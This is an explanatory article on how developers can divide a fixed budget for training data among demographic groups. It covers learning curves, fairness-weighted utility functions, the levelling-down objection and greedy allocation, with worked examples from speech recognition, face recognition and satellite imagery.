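# Choosing which demographic groups to collect training data for: greedy allocation and its difficulties

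## Why does a model work worse for some groups, and when can more data help?

A machine-learning model is a program that learns to make predictions from examples, called its training set, instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Developers keep a separate set of examples, the test set, only to measure how well the finished model does. When the examples are about people (recordings of speech, photographs of faces, medical records), a model can score well on average and still do badly for part of the population. To check for this, developers divide the test set into groups, which are parts of the population defined in advance, for example by sex, age or dialect. Group performance is how well the trained model does, on average, on new people from a group.

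Collecting more training examples from chosen groups is one remedy, but examples cost money, so a developer with a fixed budget has to decide which groups to spend it on. Greedy allocation divides the budget in steps. The developer spends a small part of it on the group whose data is expected to bring the largest improvement, estimates the improvements again, and repeats until the budget runs out.

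Speech recognition software makes more errors for some groups than for others. The usual measure is the word error rate, roughly the share of words that the software gets wrong. According to *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (2026), Koenecke and colleagues tested five commercial recognisers in 2020 and found average rates of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. The gap persisted when both groups said identical phrases, so differences in wording could not explain it. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (2025) reports average rates across four commercial recognisers of 15% for Caucasian American speakers, 20% for African American speakers, 21% for Yakama speakers (a Native American people) and 23% for ChicanX speakers. The recordings differ from those of 2020, so the two sets of figures are weak evidence of how far the gap has narrowed.

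Such gaps have several causes. The survey *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (2025) gives the make-up of the training data as the primary one, because a model learns a way of speaking poorly from few examples. This is often right, but extra data helps little or not at all with the other causes.

### Variance, bias and noise

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split a group's error into three parts. Imagine that a developer could draw the training set afresh many times from the same population and train a new model on each draw. For any one person, the predictions of these models would scatter around a typical prediction, which is their average if the models predict a number and their majority vote if they predict yes or no. Variance is the error due to that scatter. Bias is the gap between the typical prediction and the best prediction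 that anyone could make from the information on record about the person. (This technical sense of the word is separate from prejudice.) Noise is the error that remains even with the best prediction, because two people with identical records can have different outcomes. Averaged over the people in a group:

error = noise + bias + variance

This is a plain sum when the error is the squared difference between prediction and outcome. When a prediction is either right or wrong, the noise and variance terms are multiplied by weights, some of which are negative. For example, if the majority vote for a person differs from the best prediction, a model that disagrees with the majority makes the best prediction, so variance lowers the error for that person.

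More data mainly reduces variance. If a developer has only fifty recordings of a dialect, half of them could by chance come from people who mumble, but chance hardly affects the mix in fifty thousand. Reducing bias takes a more flexible model. A straight line can't fit a curved relation well however many points the developer has, and extra points can at most move the line towards one group and away from another. Noise can fall only if the developer records something new about each person. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) follows convention in calling noise irreducible, but Chen and colleagues point out that this is true only for a given set of recorded facts.

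To illustrate what this means for a budget, we can compare two hypothetical groups, each with 1,000 training examples and a squared error of 20. We assume that variance is inversely proportional to the number of examples from the group, and that noise and bias stay fixed.

| Group | Noise | Bias | Variance | Error at 1,000 examples | At 2,000 | At 10,000 | With unlimited data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
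| A | 4 | 1 | 15 | 20 | 12.5 | 6.5 | 5 |
| B | 15 | 4 | 1 | 20 | 19.5 | 19.1 | 19 |

The two groups have the same error on a test set. A second thousand examples would reduce group A's error by 7.5 points and group B's by half a point, so in practice only A benefits from more data. A better model could remove up to 4 points of B's error, and new information about each person might remove some of the other 15.

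The error figures for each group trace out a learning curve, the function that gives a group's expected performance for each amount of training data. Group A also shows diminishing returns: the second thousand examples remove 7.5 points of error, and the next eight thousand together remove only 6. Chen and colleagues assume that, once a group has enough examples, its error follows a curve of the form

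error = α · n^(−β) + δ

where n is the number of examples from the group. The number α sets how much error more data can still remove, β how quickly it goes, and δ is the floor that no amount of data gets below, made up of noise and whatever bias is left. In the table β is 1, and the floors are 5 and 19.

The same researchers tried the split on real data and found that the value of more examples varied a good deal. One task was to predict from census records of 32,561 people who earned over $50,000 a year. Their model missed 38.8% of the high earners among men and 44.8% among women. When they enlarged the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 people, with the same mix of sexes, the gap in this rate fell by 40%. The model also wrongly predicted a high income for 11.1% of lower-earning men and 3.3% of lower-earning women, a gap of about 8 percentage points. The fitted curves suggest that this gap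 would still be about 8 points with unlimited data. Noise may be part of the reason, since one method estimated it at 10 to 19% for men and 4 to 7% for women. If noise differs between groups, a developer can equalise their errors only by adding new information or by accepting worse predictions than the records allow.

The results were more hopeful for predicting a book's star rating from the text of a review. The squared error was 0.224 for male authors and 0.358 for female authors. Chen and colleagues extrapolated that collecting more reviews for the less represented gender might close the gap entirely, but they did not collect them.

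A group's size alone is a poor guide to how well a model works for it. In a third task, predicting deaths among 25,879 intensive-care patients, Hispanic patients had the lowest error even though they made up only 3.4% of the data, while White patients made up 70.8%.

### Gender Shades and its aftermath

The best-known case of targeted data collection followed an audit of commercial face-analysis software. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three systems that label a face as male or female. Two existing collections of test photographs were 79.6% and 86.2% lighter-skinned, so Buolamwini and Gebru assembled a new one balanced by gender and skin type. Error rates were as high as 34.7% for darker-skinned women, but at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

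Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018. All three audited companies (IBM, Microsoft and Megvii) had released new versions within seven months of the first audit. Their error rates had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points for darker-skinned women and by 5.7 to 8.3 points overall. Amazon and Kairos, which were not in the original audit, had error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% for darker-skinned women.

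It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from data. *Representation Matters* (Rolf, Worledge and colleagues, 2021) reports that companies selectively collected additional data in response to the audit. But Microsoft listed three changes together in its June 2018 announcement: larger and revised datasets, new data collection aimed at skin tone, gender and age, and an improved classifier. The improved classifier could have lowered bias while the new data lowered variance, and comparing error rates from before and after cannot separate the two effects.

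Large differences remain in face recognition, a related task in which software looks for the same person in different photographs. UK police use a program from the company Cognitec to search about 19 million custody images. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports how often the program returned a false candidate when the person was not in the database. At a match threshold of 0.8, this happened in 0.04% of searches for White subjects, 4.0% for Asian subjects and 5.5% for Black subjects. Raising the threshold to 0.9 removed every false candidate in the test, but the program then failed to return the right person first in about 8% of searches for people who were in the database, and in 13% of those for Black subjects. The government's *Summary* (2025) of the test says that the Home Office has bought a replacement that can run at settings without significant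 differences between groups. Other systems also perform differently across groups. In *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison* (2026), one system wrongly matched different people 8.7 times as often for Indian faces as for White ones, and across seven openly available systems the ratio between the worst and best group was 2.8 to 3.6 on photographs.

Speech recognition gives little reason to expect that ever larger training sets will close such gaps without anyone choosing groups. Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots*, ran 16 recognisers from 2021 to 2025 on eight sets of recordings and compared a standard accent with the accent that the systems handled worst. The average gap in word error rate ranged from 9 percentage points, between southern British and Irish English, to 26 points, between mainstream US and Vietnamese-accented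 English. The gap narrowed reliably over the years in only two of the eight sets, and in one of those it widened again with the latest releases. The recognisers differ in much besides their training data, so the comparison cannot isolate a cause. Still, a developer who wants to improve recognition of a particular accent has reason to collect recordings of that accent specifically.

### The decision in symbols

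Cai, Encarnacion and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Sampling Strategies to Construct Equitable Training Datasets*, give the choice a precise form. There are K groups, with numbers from 1 to K. One training example from group k costs c_k, and the developer has a total budget B, which can cover time and effort as well as money. An allocation n = (n_1, n_2, …, n_K) lists how many examples to collect from each group. The developer can afford it if

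c_1 n_1 + c_2 n_2 + … + c_K n_K ≤ B

Costs matter because examples from some groups are harder to get. Cai and colleagues illustrate this with a model that detects deforestation in satellite images, where the groups are four countries. Labeling an image costs 1 unit in three of the countries and 2 units in the fourth. A budget of 1,000 units covers exactly 200 images from each country, with two fifths of the budget going to the fourth.

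The learning curve of group k, M_k(n), is the group's expected performance after training on allocation n. The expectation averages over which examples end up in the training set and which new people from group k the model is applied to. This assumes each group's examples are random draws from that group. M_k depends on the whole list n, not only on n_k, because examples from one group can change the results for another. Higher values of M_k are better, so a curve for error has to be flipped vertically first.

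In the satellite example, M_k is the square root of a weighted count of images. With 200 images from each country, M_k is 19.5 for the first country. Adding 100 images from that country would raise M_k by 2.4, and another 100 would raise it by 2.2.

The developer wants the allocation within budget that gives the best set of values M_1(n), …, M_K(n), where "best" depends on how much weight each group should get. If the learning curves were known and flattened out in this way, and the objective were a weighted sum of the groups' performances, standard optimisation software could find the best allocation. But developers rarely know the curves before they collect the data, so a method that proceeds in steps is attractive.

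All of this takes the groups as given. Rolf and colleagues also assume that each person belongs to exactly one group, so a developer who cares about both sex and ethnicity has to define combined groups at the start. The choice of groups can matter a great deal. In the police test, the false-candidate rate was 5.5% for Black subjects overall, but 0.4% for Black men and 9.9% for Black women. Finer groups are also smaller, which makes their error rates harder to measure well. The National Physical Laboratory had 401 people to search for, and 60 of them were Black women.

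## What should the allocation try to maximise?

Once the groups are fixed, a developer still needs a way to rank the sets of performances that different allocations would produce. One allocation might bring three groups to performances of 2, 3 and 4, while another might bring all three to 2.5. Neither is better for every group. Cai and colleagues compare such allocations using a utility U(M_1, …, M_K), a single number computed from all the group performances. The developer looks for the allocation within budget that has the highest utility.

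The formulas researchers use for utility U differ mainly in how much U rises when one group's performance improves. The partial derivative ∂U/∂M_k measures this rise per unit of performance when group k improves slightly and the other groups stay the same.

### The weighted sum

The simplest formula, and the one Cai and colleagues mostly use, is

U = a_1 M_1 + a_2 M_2 + … + a_K M_K

where the numbers a_k are the group weights, none of them negative. One more unit of performance in group k is worth a_k, however well or badly that group and the others are doing. If group 1 has a weight of 1 and group 3 a weight of 1.5, the developer should accept a loss of up to 1.5 units in group 1 for a gain of one unit in group 3.

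Maximising average accuracy without explicit weights in effect weights each group by its size. Rosenfeld and Xu (2025) point out in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* that this gives every person's correct prediction the same value, which is already a judgement about how to share accuracy out.

### A penalty for inequality

Gaps between groups have no effect on the weighted sum. A developer who wants to narrow them can subtract a penalty for each group's distance from the average performance M̄:

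U = (a_1 M_1 + … + a_K M_K) − b (|M_1 − M̄| + … + |M_K − M̄|)

With two groups, each is half the gap away from the average, so the penalty is b times the gap. A unit of improvement is worth a_k + b in the weaker group, because it narrows the gap by one unit, and a_k − b in the stronger group, because it widens the gap by one unit. The value for the stronger group is negative if b is larger than a_k.

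With more groups, improving one of them also raises the average by 1/K of the improvement. This moves the average towards the groups above it and away from the groups below it. If no group is exactly at the average, adding up these changes gives the worth of one more unit in group k:

- a_k + 2b × (number of groups above the average) / K, if group k is below the average
- a_k − 2b × (number of groups below the average) / K, if group k is above the average

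Cai and colleagues show what can go wrong by comparing group performances of (1, 1, 1) and (2, 3, 4). If every weight is 1, the equal performances have no penalty and a utility of 3. The unequal ones have a sum of 9 and distances of 1, 0 and 1 from their average of 3, so their utility is 9 − 2b. If b is more than 3, a developer maximising utility would choose (1, 1, 1), which is worse for every group.

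Even with a smaller penalty, utility can fall when a group improves. Suppose b is 1 and the best group improves from 4 to 5 while the others stay at 2 and 3. The sum rises by 1, but the distances now add up to 3⅓ instead of 2, so utility falls from 7 to 6⅔. With weights of 1, the developer can be sure that no improvement lowers utility only if b is at most K/(2(K − 1)), which is 0.75 for three groups. Rosenfeld and Xu list a version that subtracts a penalty on the squared distances from the plain average. It can also fall when a group improves, and here it too ranks (1, 1, 1) first once the penalty factor exceeds 3.

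### Logarithms and powers

Cai and colleagues suggest another way to favour weaker groups, which is to take the logarithm of each performance before adding:

U = log M_1 + log M_2 + … + log M_K

One more unit of performance in group k is then worth 1/M_k. With performances of (2, 3, 4), the values are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, so improving the weakest group counts twice as much as improving the strongest. Because 1/M_k is always positive, an improvement never lowers utility. The utility of (1, 1, 1) is 0 and that of (2, 3, 4) is log 24, or about 3.2.

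Under this formula, equal percentage gains count equally. As *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes, multiplying one group's scores by a constant therefore never changes which option is best. Moving the zero point can change it, though. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions correctly 90% of the time for one group and 80% for another. A small gain is worth 1.125 times as much in the second group. If the developer instead measures performance as percentage points above the 50% expected from guessing, the scores are 40 and 30, and the same gain is worth 1.33 times as much in the second group.

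Performances near zero cause practical problems. *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (2024) describes scaling up estimated benefits to a minimum of 1 before using an equivalent formula. *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning* (2021) considers a case where each person in a group scores 1 with some small probability and 0 otherwise. If that probability is 1%, a test set of 100 people will contain no successes 37% of the time, in which case the logarithm of the measured performance is minus infinity.

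The logarithm is one member of a family of formulas, the weighted power means:

(w_1 M_1^p + … + w_K M_K^p)^(1/p)

Here the weights w_k add up to 1. When p is 1, the formula gives the weighted average. As p approaches 0, it ranks allocations as a weighted sum of logarithms does, and as p falls towards minus infinity, only the weakest group counts. With equal weights, one more unit for a group at 2 is worth 2^(1−p) times as much as one more unit for a group at 4. This factor is 1 when p is 1, 2 when p is 0, and 64 when p is −5.

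According to *Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning* (2024), a few standard axioms of welfare economics leave only sums of logarithms or powers as candidates for the objective. One of these axioms, the Pigou–Dalton principle, favours transfers from the better off to the worse off. The axioms do not fix the exponent p, so a developer who accepts them still has to decide how strongly to favour weaker groups.

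### The worst-off group

At the far end of that family, utility is the lowest of the group performances:

U = min(M_1, …, M_K)

This utility equals the value for the weakest group. Raising that group's value by one unit adds 1 to the utility until the group catches up with the next-weakest. Raising any other group's value adds nothing. If two groups tie for last place, improving only one of them also adds nothing. The utility is 1 for (1, 1, 1) and 2 for both (2, 2, 2) and (2, 3, 4). A developer can break ties like the one between the last two by comparing the second-weakest groups, then the third-weakest, and so on.

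*Active Sampling for Min-Max Fairness* (Abernethy, Awasthi and colleagues, 2020) presents a training method that draws examples from whichever group is currently worst off, and discusses the objection that one hard-to-learn group can absorb all the effort. Groups A and B from the earlier table illustrate this problem. A developer who can collect 11,000 examples and cares only about the higher of the two errors would collect about 9,900 of them from B, and both groups would end with an error of 19.1. With 10,000 examples from A and 1,000 from B, the errors would be 6.5 and 20. The first allocation therefore lowers group B's error by 0.9 points but raises group A's by 12.6.

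As a compromise, Abernethy and colleagues propose measuring each group's performance partly on the whole population. If the population makes up a fraction t of the measurement, one more unit in a group is worth t times that group's population share, plus 1 − t if the group is the weakest.

The choice of formula can change which allocation is chosen. In the satellite example, the allocation with the highest plain sum spends the whole budget on 500 images from country 1 and 500 from country 4, though countries 2 and 3 still benefit somewhat from those images. Another allocation within the budget gives all four countries the same performance.

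| | 500 images each from countries 1 and 4 | Same performance in every country |
|---|---|---|
| Performances | 25.5, 17.3, 17.3, 25.5 | 18.8, 18.8, 18.8, 18.8 |
| Sum, all weights 1 | 86 | 75 |
| Sum with penalty, b = 1 | 69 | 75 |
| Sum of logarithms | 12.2 | 11.7 |
| Worst-off country | 17.3 | 18.8 |

### Equality, priority and levelling down

In philosophy, egalitarians, in the sense relevant here, hold that it is bad in itself for some people to be worse off than others. Prioritarians hold that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, regardless of how other people are doing. The sum of logarithms fits the prioritarian view, because the worth of an improvement, 1/M_k, depends only on the group's own performance. With the penalty, an improvement's worth depends on how the group performs relative to the others, which fits the egalitarian view.

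*Egalitarianism Defended* (Temkin, 2003) illustrates the difference between the two views with two well-off sisters, Andrea and Becky, of whom Becky is slightly worse off. If Becky finds a $20 bill, a prioritarian thinks this is equally good whether everyone else is richer or poorer than the sisters, while an egalitarian thinks it is better if everyone else is richer.

The best-known argument against egalitarianism is the levelling-down objection. If inequality is bad in itself, then harming the better off until everyone is equal is an improvement in one respect, even if it helps nobody. In the standard example, blinding everyone who can see would be better in one way. The penalty formula has the same consequence, because moving from (2, 3, 4) to (2, 2, 2) removes a penalty of 2b even though no group gains.

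Temkin accepts that a world where only some people are blind is in one respect worse than a world where everyone is blind, because it is unfair to those who cannot see. But equality is only one value among several, so blinding the sighted would still be worse overall. Temkin also questions the assumption that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone. Most people think it is bad in one way if vicious people fare better than saints, even if the saints would be no better off otherwise.

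In the formula, this reply means keeping b small. With three groups, weights of 1 and b no higher than 0.75, levelling down never raises utility. Parfit (2012) does not think this is enough, because a theory can reach the right overall verdicts and still be wrong about which facts make an outcome better. On this view, the penalty is a mistake even when b is tiny. The objection also has a version about what people ought to do, and *Egalitarian nonconsequentialism and the levelling down objection* (2018) argues that appealing to several values does not adequately answer that version either.

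Levelling down is a practical risk in machine learning because many fairness criteria require equal error rates or equal rates of favourable decisions, and a developer can meet them by making the model worse for the better-served group. Hu and Chen (2019), in *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*, proved that for a common type of classifier, tightening a limit on the difference between groups can reduce the number of people in each group who receive a favourable decision. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) prevents levelling down by combining equality with a baseline for each group. Borrowing a standard from another theory of justice is a less reliable safeguard. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) warns that if a criterion requires the worst-off members of each group to be equally well off, a developer can satisfy it by making them all worse off.

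A developer choosing what data to collect could level down by leaving part of the budget unspent. There seems to be little reason to do this unless the gaps themselves do harm. O'Neill argues in *What Should Egalitarians Believe?* that we have to know how an inequality is bad before we can say where a principle of equality applies. Suppose an employer ranks job applicants by software transcripts of their interviews. Better transcripts for one group can keep other applicants from getting jobs, even if those applicants' transcripts also improve a little. In this case (2, 3, 4) may not be better for everyone, and a penalty on gaps can account for the effects of competition that the performance figures leave out. When gaps do no such harm, the sum of logarithms is a safer way to favour weaker groups.

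### Setting the weights

Cai and colleagues compare three sets of weights in a simulation of polygenic risk scores, which estimate a person's risk of a disease from their DNA. The simulation has two groups, people of European descent and people of African descent. A group's performance is the average net benefit per person from treating those whose estimated risk is high.

Weighting each group by its share of the population maximises the total benefit, since a unit of benefit counts the same whoever receives it. With equal weights, each group counts the same whatever its size, so if one group is 80% of the population and the other 20%, each person in the smaller group counts four times as much as each person in the larger one. The result also depends on how the developer draws the groups, because splitting one group in two doubles its total weight.

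The third option gives extra weight to a group that earlier work mostly left out. People of African ancestry made up 2% of participants in studies linking genes to disease, and people of European ancestry 78%, so Cai and colleagues tried a weight of 1.5 for the African-descent group and 1 for the European-descent group. This can favour a different group than weighting by low performance would. They designed their simulation so that the scores worked better for the African-descent group, which meant a sum of logarithms would have favoured the European-descent group.

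The extra weight changed little compared with equal weights, because any further gain for the African-descent group would have meant a large loss for the other group. In the satellite example, giving country 4 a weight of 1.5 moves 357 of the 1,000 images from country 1 to country 4. Country 4's performance rises from 25.5 to 30.0, and country 1's falls from 25.5 to 20.0. A developer can run this kind of comparison before choosing weights, within whatever limits the law sets.

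Weighting performance by population share is easy to confuse with proportional sampling, which sets the number of examples from each group by its population share. To see the difference, suppose a developer can afford 1,000 examples, group 1 is 80% of the population and group 2 is 20%, and each group's performance is the square root of its number of examples. Proportional sampling takes 800 and 200. The developer who weights performance by population share maximises

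0.8 √n_1 + 0.2 √n_2

The best allocation is 941 and 59, which gives the smaller group fewer examples than proportional sampling would. But if group 2's performance rises four times as fast, so that M_2 is 4√n_2, the best allocation is 500 and 500. The best allocation therefore depends on how many examples a gain takes, which the learning curves determine, as well as on how much weight the population shares give that gain. The simulation resembles the second case. With population-share weights, Cai and colleagues' method sampled more people of African descent than proportional sampling did, and it performed better both for that group and overall.

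### Auditing an allocation

The same calculation can help an outsider to judge a dataset that already exists. An auditor chooses a utility, finds the highest value that any allocation within the developer's budget could reach, and subtracts the value of the allocation the developer actually chose:

audit gap = (highest utility within the budget) − (utility of the chosen allocation)

Cai and colleagues suggest that a large gap is a sign that the developer's implied priorities differ from the auditor's, but it can also be a sign of poor planning. In the satellite example, suppose an auditor cares about average performance across the four countries, which can reach 21.4. A developer who gave country 4 a weight of 1.5 reaches 21.2, a gap of about 0.25. A developer who collected 200 images from each country seemed to agree with the auditor that the countries matter equally, yet reaches only 18.8,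 a gap of 2.6. Most of that gap comes from overlooking costs and learning curves.

Another approach is to work out which weights would make the chosen allocation the best one. Hu and Chen show that at the best allocation, weight times marginal benefit is the same for every recipient, so the implied weights are inversely proportional to the marginal benefits. In the earlier table, with 1,000 examples from each group, one more example lowers the error by about 0.015 points in group A and 0.001 in group B. If examples from the two groups cost the same, equal sampling is the best choice only for a developer who values group B's performance 15 times as much as group A's. *Learning Social Welfare Functions* (2024) treats the more general problem of inferring both the weights and the power p from a decision-maker's choices. Weights inferred this way describe what a developer values only if the developer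 knew the learning curves and was trying to find the best allocation.

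## How does the greedy rule choose the next group?

The greedy rule suits a developer who can buy data in instalments and learn from each one. Cai and colleagues have in mind, for instance, a remote workforce that labels examples online. The developer first fixes the step s, which is the sum to spend before choosing again, and then proceeds as follows:

1. Start from some allocation n = (n_1, …, n_K).
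2. For each group i, estimate what the utility would be after spending s more on that group. The money buys s/c_i examples, so n_i rises by s/c_i and the rest of the allocation stays the same.
3. Buy from the group with the largest estimate.
4. Retrain the model and measure every group's performance on the test set.
5. Repeat from point 2 until the budget runs out.

Computer scientists call a rule greedy if it takes the option with the largest immediate gain, regardless of later steps. Whether this does any harm depends on the shape of the learning curves.

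### Gain per unit of money

A group's marginal gain is the rise in utility that the developer expects from spending the next step on it. When the utility is a weighted sum and the step is small,

marginal gain of group i ≈ s × (a_1 ∂M_1/∂n_i + … + a_K ∂M_K/∂n_i) / c_i

Here ∂M_k/∂n_i is a slope of group k's learning curve, the rise in group k's performance per extra example from group i. The sum covers every group because examples from group i may also help the others. Since s is the same for all groups, the ranking depends only on the sum of the weighted slopes divided by the price c_i. An example that helps twice as much but costs three times as much therefore ranks lower.

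*Learning from Biased and Costly Data Sources* (Harding, Singh and Kandasamy, 2026) gives an example in which price changes the best choice. Researchers have $1,000 to estimate the average body mass index in a state where 25% of adults are physically active. A rural clinic, whose patients have the same mix as the state, charges $2 per measurement. An urban clinic, where 80% of patients are active, charges $1. Spending everything at the rural clinic buys 500 measurements that match the state's mix. After those 500, one more measurement from either clinic would improve the estimate by the same amount if the researchers correct for the mix and body mass index varies equally among active and inactive adults. The urban measurement costs half as much, so it is the better purchase. The best plan is 152 urban and 424 rural measurements, which is as accurate as about 529 measurements in the state's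 own proportions.

Harding and colleagues can fix this plan in advance because they know each clinic's mix and how accuracy depends on the number of measurements. A developer training a model rarely knows as much. The greedy rule requires only the local slopes, so a developer with 200 examples from each group has to predict how much the next few will help, not how the model would perform with 5,000. Long extrapolations are risky. Mahmood, Lucas and colleagues (2022) warn in *Optimizing Data Collection for Machine Learning* that small errors in a fitted learning curve can lead a developer to collect far too much data or far too little. Local slopes are uncertain too, but the developer can estimate them from the effect of recent purchases and correct the estimates after the next one.

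### The four countries, purchase by purchase

In the satellite example the learning curves are known, so we can follow the rule exactly. The budget is still 1,000 units, and the country whose images cost 2 units instead of 1 is country 3. Each country's performance is the square root of an effective sample size, in which images from other countries count 0.3 each:

M_1 = √(n_1 + 0.3 n_2 + 0.3 n_3 + 0.3 n_4)

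The formulas for countries 3 and 4 have the same pattern, with a country's own images counting 1. In country 2, the country's own images count only 0.5:

M_2 = √(0.3 n_1 + 0.5 n_2 + 0.3 n_3 + 0.3 n_4)

Suppose the developer weights the countries equally, starts with no images and spends 1 unit of money at each step. The table shows how much the first unit raises the sum of the four performances, and how much the second unit raises it if the first went to country 1.

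| Country | Images per unit of money | Gain from the first unit | Gain from the second unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.64 | 1.09 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.35 | 0.94 |
| 3 | ½ | 1.87 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 1 | 2.64 | 1.19 |

An image from country 1 raises that country's performance from 0 to 1 and each of the others from 0 to √0.3, or about 0.55, for a total gain of 2.64. Cai and colleagues interpret half an image as a 50% chance of buying a whole one.

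Countries 1 and 4 tie for the first unit. If the developer buys it from country 1, the second should come from country 4, because the square root flattens as the effective sample grows. Another image from country 1 would raise that country's performance from 1 to 1.41, a gain of 0.41, while an image from country 4 would raise country 4's performance from 0.55 to 1.14, a gain of 0.59. Each country's images also slightly improve the other's performance, which narrows the difference but doesn't reverse it. After the second purchase the countries tie again, so the developer keeps alternating between them and ends with 500 images from each.

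Prices affect the choice of country right to the end. With that allocation, one more image from country 3 would add 0.049 to the sum of performances, compared with 0.043 for an image from country 1 or 4 and 0.035 for one from country 2. A developer who ranked countries by gain per image would therefore buy from country 3 next. But an image from country 3 costs 2 units, so its gain per unit of money is only 0.025, the lowest of the four.

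### Comparison with simpler rules

Cai and colleagues compare this result with three common rules. Equal sampling collects the same number of images from every country. Proportional sampling here collects images in proportion to land area, which is 2 million km² each for countries 1, 2 and 3 and 1 million km² for country 4. Worst-group sampling always collects next from the country with the lowest current performance.

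| Rule | Images from countries 1, 2, 3, 4 | Performances | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 200, 200, 200, 200 | 19.5, 16.7, 19.5, 19.5 | 18.8 |
| Proportional | 222, 222, 222, 111 | 19.7, 16.7, 19.7, 17.6 | 18.4 |
| Worst-group | 133, 467, 133, 133 | 18.8, 18.8, 18.8, 18.8 | 18.8 |
| Greedy, equal weights | 500, 0, 0, 500 | 25.5, 17.3, 17.3, 25.5 | 21.4 |
| Greedy, country 4 weighted 1.5 | 143, 0, 0, 857 | 20.0, 17.3, 17.3, 30.0 | 21.2 |

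Most of the greedy rule's advantage over equal sampling comes from not paying country 3's price. A developer who dropped only country 3 and split the money evenly among the other three would reach an average of 20.7. Dropping country 2 as well raises the average to 21.4.

Worst-group sampling spends heavily on exactly these two countries. To see why, let N be the total number of images. The effective sample is 0.3N + 0.7n_1 in country 1, with the same pattern in countries 3 and 4, and 0.3N + 0.2n_2 in country 2. All four are equal when countries 1, 3 and 4 have the same number of images and country 2 has 3.5 times as many. The total cost is then

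n_1 + 3.5 n_1 + 2 n_1 + n_1 = 7.5 n_1 = 1,000

so n_1 is about 133 and n_2 about 467. Nearly half the budget goes to country 2, where an extra image does the least for its own country, and another 267 units go to country 3. For a developer who cares only about the worst-off country this is money well spent, since no other allocation within the budget lifts all four countries above 18.8. It is a poor way to raise the average, because the rule looks at how low a country's performance is and ignores how fast it would rise.

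With a weight of 1.5 on country 4, the greedy rule still chooses images only from countries 1 and 4. Replacing an image from country 1 with one from country 4 adds 0.7 to country 4's effective sample, subtracts 0.7 from country 1's, and leaves the other countries' unchanged. Such swaps raise utility until country 4's performance is 1.5 times country 1's. At that point, country 4's performance is 30 and country 1's is 20, with six images from country 4 for every one from country 1.

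### What the best average hides

Neither country 2 nor country 3 gets any images. Country 2 still performs slightly better than under equal sampling (17.3 against 16.7), because the developer can afford 1,000 images in total instead of 800. Country 3 performs worse (17.3 against 19.5).

A moderate preference for weaker groups would not change this. If the developer maximised the sum of logarithms instead, the best allocation would still be 500 images each from countries 1 and 4. If the developer maximised a weighted sum, with weights of 1 for the other countries, country 3 would need a weight of more than about 4.1 for the best allocation to include any images from it. A developer who finds the result unacceptable could set a minimum number of images per country, or a minimum performance, before applying the rule.

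Country 3's performance of 17.3 also depends entirely on images from elsewhere. In this example the developer knows that each of those images counts 0.3. In a real project the figure could be much lower, and the developer could find out only by testing on images from country 3.

A developer needs some data from every group anyway, because they can hardly measure a group's slope without any examples from it. In their simulation of polygenic risk scores, Cai and colleagues started with 500 examples from each of the two groups. But in the satellite example, first buying 50 images from each country would cost 250 units and lower the best achievable average from 21.4 to 20.8.

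### Step size and batches

With known learning curves, the size of the step makes little difference in the satellite example. A single step of 1,000 units would spend everything on country 1 and give an average of 20.9. Two steps of 500 give the best allocation, which divides the money evenly between countries 1 and 4. Five steps of 200 can't produce an even split, but the average is only 0.02 below the best. Large steps do more harm when a group's gains fall quickly, because the developer commits to the whole purchase before seeing the gains fall.

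When the developer has to estimate the gains, small steps make them harder to detect and require more rounds of training. With 200 images from each country, one more image from country 1 raises that country's performance by about 0.03, while 100 more raise it by 2.4. Random variation in training and testing can easily hide the smaller change. For the polygenic risk scores, Cai and colleagues chose a step of 100 out of a total of 5,000 examples, which left 40 steps after the initial 1,000. *ActiveCQ* (2025) reports the same trade-off in a related problem, choosing data to estimate the effects of treatments, where smaller batches gave better results but needed more training runs.

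Collection often comes in batches. *Slice Tuner* (2020), a system that decides how much data to acquire for each part of a dataset, treats acquisition as the most expensive stage and uses extra computing to limit it. Mahmood and colleagues describe a company that hires drivers and annotators to collect road images and plans its purchases once a year for five years. In medical imaging, another round of collection takes more of clinicians' expensive time. A developer in either position may be able to choose again only a few times.

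A few rounds of collection can be enough to save a lot of data when there are many groups. Haghtalab, Montasser and Qiao (2025), in *Sample-Adaptivity Tradeoff in On-Demand Sampling*, study a developer who wants a low error in every group and knows that some perfect predictor exists. In a rough version of one of their constructions, one of 100 groups needs 10,000 examples, ten need 1,000 and the other 89 need 100, but nobody knows which are which. A developer with a single round has to collect 10,000 from every group, or a million in all. With three rounds, the developer can collect 100 from every group, then 1,000 from each of the 11 whose errors are still high, then 10,000 from the one whose error is still high after that, for a total of 31,000.

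Haghtalab and colleagues prove that collecting data in three rounds can reduce the main part of the data requirement from a multiple of the number of groups to a multiple of that number's square root. The saving is much smaller with four groups. Their goal also differs from maximising a weighted sum, so the result supports collecting in rounds but does not establish how many rounds the greedy rule needs.

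A developer can also adjust purchases within a batch, before retraining. Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gaps*, did this for a model that predicts which places people will visit next, using groups inferred from movement patterns and census figures. Retraining after every new person would have taken too much computing, so they retrained after every 1,000 people. Within each batch they updated the chances of choosing from each group after every 50 people. The weight for a group with accuracy z and x people so far was proportional to

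1 / [z (x + 1)]^β

where a larger β favours groups with low accuracy and few people more strongly. With β at 100, the accuracy gaps between all pairs of groups added up to 15.8 percentage points for the better of two models, compared with 25.2 when they sampled people uniformly. Overall accuracy was about 50% in both cases.

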